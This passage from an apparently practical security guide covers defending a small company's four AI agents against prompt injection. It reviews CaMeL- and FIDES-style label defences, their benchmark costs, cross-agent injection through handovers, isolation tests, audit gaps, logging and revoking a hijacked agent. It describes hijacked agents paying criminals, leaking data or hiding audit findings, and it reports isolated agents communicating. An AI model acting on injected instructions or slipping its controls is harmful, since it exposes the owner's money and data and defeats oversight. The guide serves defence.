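2. A second model, without tools, reads the outside text and returns values that the program asks for.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from and checks the security policy before each tool call.

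As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injected instruction can't send orders back to the model that wrote the plan.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) examines 144 pairs of banking tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark. In 97 of them, the attacker needs an action that the plan for the user's task would never include, so fixing the plan first generally stops the attack. In the other 47, the planned actions could be enough for the attacker, for example if the plan already includes a payment and the attacker only has to change where it goes. An invoice with a criminal's account number belongs to this group, so stopping the attack depends on the policy.

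### What labels cost in completed tasks

In FIDES's own tests, 152 injections succeeded against an undefended agent and none with FIDES's policies on. *SecureClaw* (2026), which ran CaMeL on the full AgentDojo set, reported no successes in 629 attacks. FIDES and CaMeL also failed at many ordinary tasks. The table shows the share of tasks each completed without an attack, comparing FIDES with an undefended agent and CaMeL with a version that had its policies switched off.

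| System and tasks | Comparison | Policies on | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, office work, GPT-4o | 75% | 59% | Costa and colleagues |
| FIDES, banking, GPT-4o | 98.8% | 52.5% | Costa and colleagues |
| CaMeL, banking, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% | *The LLMbda Calculus* |
| CaMeL, all 97 tasks | Not reported | 29.9% | *SecureClaw* |

These figures are much worse than CaMeL's early reputation suggested. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL performs tasks about as well as an unprotected agent. The later runs used different models and an adapted version of the software, which may explain part of the gap. But *Kairos* (2026) also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the harmless tasks, so it is safer to assume a large loss in task performance.

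Some of the loss should shrink as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without security policies on a benchmark of industrial maintenance work. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

The loss from the policies is harder to reduce because some tasks require exactly what the policy forbids. Costa and colleagues found that in many banking tasks the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so FIDES correctly blocks the payment, however good the model is. FIDES's results may also slightly overstate its performance, because the researchers marked as untrusted the data fields that the benchmark's attacks used, and an owner wouldn't know those fields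 in advance.

*The LLMbda Calculus* tries a compromise in its own agent, Randori. Before the agent reads particular outside values, the plan can approve their use. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the share CaMeL completed with policies on. Across three models, the attack succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's original evaluation had a failure of the same kind. Even when labels show that an outsider wrote the account number, the agent can't tell from them whether it is the right one.

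The two designs also differ in how many tokens they use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the tokens of an undefended agent, and the FIDES version added 29.6 times, because it sent the full history back to the planning model at every step.

### Labels have to survive the handover

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent separately isn't enough. In their example, one agent reads job applications from a database, a second summarizes them and a third sends the summary to a colleague on Slack. Each agent is protected by CaMeL. The second agent puts the summary in its request to the third, which treats the whole request as trusted. The third agent therefore follows an instruction planted in the database and also emails the applicants' details to an outsider.

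The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. The average attack success rate across the five models was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this benchmark without CaMeL, so on these tests an owner using that model would have taken on CaMeL's drawbacks for no measurable benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against relying on this result. The benchmark uses a fixed list of attacks, and in a large test where attackers adapted to the model, every leading model sometimes failed.

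The company can keep instructions and data apart without either system. Books gets its instruction to process new invoices from the owner's schedule and takes only the six fields from the checked folder. The folder works as a crude label, since everything in it came from outside.

### When labels do better than inspection

Labels work better than inspection when an agent has to read free text but its next important action doesn't depend on what the text says. Research reads hundreds of web pages and writes a report for the owner. Inspecting every page would miss some planted sentences. A rule that no session may pay, publish or send mail after reading a web page works without finding them, and it doesn't restrict Research's work because its role includes none of those actions.

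Labels are better than scans at protecting secrets that change form. A scan can recognize an access key, but it won't recognize last month's payroll total in the middle of a paragraph. A label can still show that the total came from the payroll file, unless the label was lost, for example when the total was saved to an ordinary text file.

Books is the opposite case, where comparing the values with the company's records works better than using a label. A strict label would block every payment, as SEAGENT's rule would, while a lenient one would let a criminal's account number through. The owner can also set up the comparison without replacing the agent program.

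Skills fit neither method well. Schmotz and colleagues note that systems like CaMeL and FIDES assume all instructions come from a trusted source, such as the user's request, but a skill adds someone else's instructions while the agent is working. The useful label for a skill is whether the owner approved that exact version, which the read-only library and its list of hashes already record.

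## Testing the boundaries and removing access

Once the controls are in place, the owner should try to get past them, because it is easy to set a permission on the wrong folder and an update can change a default. Isolation between agents should also be tested, not assumed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for METR, which evaluates AI models, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with each other.

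### Thirty-two checks for two domains

In the two-domain design, the boundary separates Inbox and Research from Books and Release. Each agent has two others across the boundary, which makes eight ordered pairs. Each pair has four routes to test (files, browser sessions, credentials, and messages with conversation histories), so there are 32 checks of whether something can pass from the first agent to the second.

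| From → to | Files | Browser session | Credentials | Messages and histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox → Books | **Allow invoices** | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Inbox → Release | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Research → Books | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Research → Release | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Books → Inbox | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Books → Research | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
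| Release → Inbox | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Release → Research | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The computer should refuse 31 of these and allow one, the invoice handover. The check for a stranger's route to the bank is in the Books-to-Inbox row, because on that route the bank session would pass from Books to Inbox.

The checks need markers, which are harmless items containing a phrase that appears nowhere else, such as "books-marker-7306". For a check from Books to Inbox, the owner would do this:

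| Route | Preparation | Attempts that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Put a marker file in Books's private folder | Open it as Inbox's user. As Books's user, save a marker in Inbox's folder |
| Browser session | Sign Books in to a test account | Open the same site in Inbox's browser, and look for a debugging port that Inbox can use |
| Credentials | Give Books a fake key and a connector to a test account | Read the key as Inbox's user, and use the connector from Inbox |
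| Messages and histories | Put a marker phrase in Books's conversation | Send the phrase from Books to Inbox, and search for it with Inbox's tools |

With a real bank session or key, a failed check would itself expose the company's money.

Where possible, the owner should run the attempts as the agent's operating-system user, without going through the language model. If someone asks Inbox to open Books's folder and the model declines, Inbox may still have access to it. Connectors and session tools usually work only through the agent program, so the owner has to ask the agent to use them. If the model declines, the check is inconclusive.

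A refusal also proves little if the attempt would have failed anyway, for example because of a misspelled file name. The owner should first check that Books can open its own marker, then repeat the attempt as Inbox.

The first run may produce only 28 of the 31 refusals. If each domain has one operating-system user, Research runs as the same user as Inbox, and Release as the same user as Books. Research can then save files in the invoice folder and Release can open them, so three more file checks succeed. To get all 31 refusals, the owner has to give each agent its own user and allow only Inbox and Books to access the invoice folder. The company's four-domain plan already does this. It has 12 ordered pairs and 48 checks. If the owner adds the payment-status form, its question and answer are two more planned exceptions.

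To test whether Books would obey an instruction in an invoice, which the matrix doesn't cover, the owner can send a test invoice containing a harmless instruction, such as a request to create a file with a certain name, and see whether the invoice check removes it. If any of the text reaches a language model, one test isn't enough, because an agent that obeys one such invoice in 20 would still pass 20 independent tests in a row about 36% of the time. File permissions are more predictable, so the owner learns much more from one careful test of them.

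A day or two later, the owner should search every agent's folders and histories for the markers. This can reveal a backup or synchronized folder that copies files across the boundary on a schedule.

### When to repeat the checks

The owner should repeat all the checks after an update to the operating system, browser or agent program. OSV's *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026), a February entry in a public database of software flaws, reported that in some shared deployments, OpenClaw's tools for listing, reading and messaging sessions could reach more sessions than some operators intended. The entry rates the problem as medium severity and treats it mainly as a matter of configuration and visibility. OpenClaw's default visibility has since become wider, so a setup that relied on the default and passed in early 2026 could fail now.

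A new connector needs a smaller test. The owner can attach it to a test account and try to use it from every agent on the other side of the boundary. If the connector gives access to a service that can change other accounts, such as a mailbox that receives password resets, the owner should also update the map.

### What OpenClaw's audit reports

OpenClaw's *openclaw security audit* command looks for risky settings. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* recommends using it after any configuration change. The audit takes less work than the matrix, but it mostly reads settings and file permissions and doesn't test whether agents can cross the boundaries between them.

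According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, the audit reports access between agents' sessions when at least two agents can see every session on the gateway, messaging between agents is on with a missing or empty *allow* list, and at least one agent has a session tool that the sandbox doesn't restrict. The level of the report depends on the rest of the setup.

| Four agents on one gateway | Result |
|---|---|
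| Default settings | Information |
| One agent in a sandbox | Warning |
| One agent with its own tool restrictions | Warning |
| Signs that several people can write to the agents | Warning |
| All four in sandboxes with the default session limits | No finding |

The first result is rated as information because OpenClaw treats a gateway as one trust boundary. It becomes a warning when the configuration suggests that some agents should be trusted less than others. But the configuration doesn't include the company's map, so the setup can look like one person's ordinary group of agents even when Inbox reads strangers' email and Books can pay bills. If the owner wants those two agents in separate domains, even an "information" result means the separation is missing.

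OpenClaw's *Security* presents the audit as a way to check whether a setup has drifted from the defaults. That suits someone who wants a single domain, but this company needs settings that differ from the defaults.

A missing finding doesn't prove that the agents are separate. Under the documented conditions, an *allow* list that names all four agents would remove the finding, even though it permits messages in all 12 directions. Four gateways with one agent each wouldn't trigger it either, even if all ran under the same operating-system user.

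The audit scans the code of plug-ins and skills only in its *deep* mode. According to OpenClaw's *Security audit checks*, that scan covers up to 500 source files in each plug-in or skill, skips any file larger than 1 MiB, and warns when it leaves files unchecked.

The owner can also hide findings about settings that are intentional. The audit then shows a permanent notice that it is filtering results, and its machine-readable output still lists the hidden findings. An agent's command to hide a finding goes through the ordinary approval rules for commands. By default, OpenClaw doesn't ask for approval on the host, so a hijacked agent might hide a finding. The owner should therefore look for the notice.

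The audit also doesn't test whether Inbox can use Books's bank session, or what Books's account may do at the bank. It does find some problems that the matrix could miss, such as settings in a Dropbox folder, or an agent that can't use the file-writing tool but can still change files from the command line. An automatic repair option tightens file permissions and closes some open chat groups, but it doesn't replace keys or turn off tools.

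### Log entries that tell agents apart

A log should record which agent acted, which user it acted for, which account it used, what it did, what the action affected and who or what approved it. The table shows these entries for one of Books's payments, next to what Grok Bot records about its Bots.

| Entry | Payment by Books | Grok Bot's record |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Books | An identifier for the Bot |
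| Requesting user | The owner, through a daily schedule | The Bot's owner, and usually whether a person, a routine or another Bot started the work |
| Account | Books's bank user | The connector or website, but no general field for the login |
| Action | Pay €1,840 | The tool and its result, or the text of a command |
| Target | Harlow Paper, account ending in 9315 | Web addresses without their query strings, but no file names or message recipients |
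| Approval | Automatic, for a listed supplier | Whether a person, a rule or an automatic process decided, and the outcome |

Each entry should also have a time, so the owner can match it with the bank's records.

Grok Bot records these details through a setting called Action Recording. According to xAI, the setting is available only to Enterprise teams, is off by default, and keeps records for 90 days. Enterprise teams also get separate audit logs of administrative events, such as creating a Bot or a routine. Those logs would show the creation of Books but not its payments.

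The *OpenTelemetry Export Wire Reference* from Cursor, whose servers run Grok Bot, lists the log fields. OpenTelemetry is a common format for sending logs to another system. There is no field for the approver's name, because only a Bot's owner can answer its approval requests. A personal Bot doesn't need one, but a company would if several people could approve Books's payments.

If a Bot pays a supplier by clicking through the bank portal, the records can show the portal's address and the number of clicks and screenshots, but not the amount or the account number, which the owner has to get from the bank. Enterprise teams can also choose to export prompts, answers, and the data going in and out of hosted connectors, but the export doesn't include what a Bot types into a web page.

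Some of the results are easy to misread. For example, when Grok Bot refuses to send an email, the tool returns the refusal as text but marks the result "success". A separate decision record shows the refusal. Anyone counting sent emails has to check both records or, better still, the mail service.

A record's reliability also depends on its source. Cursor observes some actions on its own servers, and a Bot can't skip those records. The Bot's computer reports others, which Cursor calls "best-effort". An attacker who controlled that computer could make its reports incomplete or false. On the company's own computer, the logs should go where the agents can't edit or delete them. They also need restricted read access, because an error message may contain a key.

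Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes similar records for Claude Cowork. The records show whether the user approved or rejected a tool action, or whether it started automatically under existing permissions. A shared identifier links everything that followed from one prompt, making it easier to trace a payment to the request that caused it.

A small company may not have an Enterprise plan for any of these products. Separate accounts at each service still help, because the bank's own records will show Books's user name. The owner should also keep Books's conversation history, because the bank's records won't include its reason for paying.

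### Removing a role or containing a hijacked agent

Suppose the owner learns on Monday morning that a stranger's email has hijacked Inbox. The same steps apply when a role is no longer needed, with less urgency:

1. **Stop its scheduled work.** Pause its routines and end any task that is running. Otherwise Inbox may request a new token or save another file during the clean-up.
2. **Revoke its tokens.** Do this at the service that issued them, and include refresh tokens. Short-lived access tokens may keep working until they expire, so check how long that takes.
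3. **End its sessions at each service.** Use the option to sign out all devices if there is one, because an attacker may have copied a cookie.
4. **Remove its connectors.** Uninstall each connector and also revoke its authorization in the mail, calendar or other service.
5. **Inspect shared files and memory.** Look at everything Inbox could write to, including invoices, skills, startup files and saved notes.
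6. **Delete the agent.** Then delete its operating-system user and private folder, after copying any records the company needs.

xAI gives a similar order for Grok Bot, with deletion of the Bot after routines, website logins, connectors and files. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* also starts by stopping the program. It then recommends closing outside access and replacing credentials before reading the logs. Reading them can take days, and a stolen key might work the whole time.

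Stopping a product can affect more than one agent. If all four agents run on one OpenClaw gateway, stopping the gateway to stop Inbox also stops Books. With separate gateways, the owner can stop Inbox and still pay the suppliers. On Grok Bot's Enterprise plan, an organization administrator can terminate a member's computer, which stops all of that member's Bots. This helps in an emergency, but the disk survives, so the next session starts with the same files. xAI warns that terminating the computer doesn't remove access.

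Step 5 needs the most judgment. The owner should hold every invoice that Inbox has saved since the attack began and check the ones that Books has already paid. Approved skills are quick to check against their saved hashes. Memory takes longer because agents change it during normal work. xAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ* also says that Auto Review, the model that checks risky actions, doesn't review memory writes. If nobody can tell which of Inbox's notes are genuine, it is safer to start again with an empty memory.

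After a hijacking, the owner should save a copy of the logs and conversation histories before changing any files. The copy should show when the attack began, what the attacker sent and what the agent did. The owner should store it where no agent can read it, because it may contain the stolen keys and the instructions that hijacked Inbox.

### Why deletion isn't enough

Deleting an agent's profile can leave most of the access it used in place. When someone deletes a Grok Bot, xAI removes its active profile, conversation and routines, but files and logins may remain on the shared computer, where other Bots can still use them. Websites receive no notice of the deletion, so the Bot's sessions stay open until they expire or someone ends them.

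Deleting the agent first also makes the clean-up harder, because the conversation may be the only record of which sites the agent opened and where it saved its files. xAI advises hiding a Bot instead of deleting it if anyone may need its work later. The owner can hide the Bot while checking the computer, as long as the routines have stopped.

Deleting data doesn't make a leaked key safe. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) describes a security researcher's report that Grok Build, a coding tool, uploaded much more of customers' code than its tasks required. Even after SpaceXAI deleted the data, developers whose code contained keys or database passwords might still have to replace them. Similarly, if Inbox emailed Release's key to a stranger, deleting the message from the mailbox wouldn't stop the stranger from using the key.

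Finally, the owner should try the test account's old token and session, which should both fail, and check that the deleted user's scheduled jobs no longer run. On OpenClaw, the owner should also check that the deletion hasn't left the *allow* list empty, because an empty list would let the remaining agents message each other.

### When all the roles share one credential

The company's four agents probably also need an account that isn't on the map, with the service that runs their language model. Giving all four the same key is convenient, but if Inbox leaks it, the owner has to revoke it, and all four agents stop working. The owner also can't tell from the key alone which agent leaked it.

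The new key can leak in the same way. If all the agents read their key from one settings file and Inbox is still running, Inbox gets the new key as soon as the owner saves it. The owner must stop Inbox and cut its access to the file before giving the new key to Books, Research and Release.

With four keys, the owner could revoke Inbox's and leave the other three agents running. This also removes a reason to delay, because an owner who knows that revoking a key will stop the day's payments may wait until evening, which gives the attacker several more hours.

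A shared login has the same effect. On Grok Bot, revoking the member's access at the company's identity provider (the service that handles its logins) ends every Bot's sessions that depend on that provider. Signing out of one website removes access only to that site, but it does so for every Bot on the computer.

### Finding access that nobody needs

Most unused access builds up through ordinary work, for example when Research needs a database for one report and keeps the login afterwards. Once a month, the owner can compare each agent's log with the map and mark any account the agent hasn't used.

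A log that goes back only 90 days can miss access that Books needs, because Books may use the tax office's website once a year. For rare jobs, the owner can remove the access and write down how to restore it. If Books needs a login for one week in April, the owner can leave it disabled for the rest of the year.
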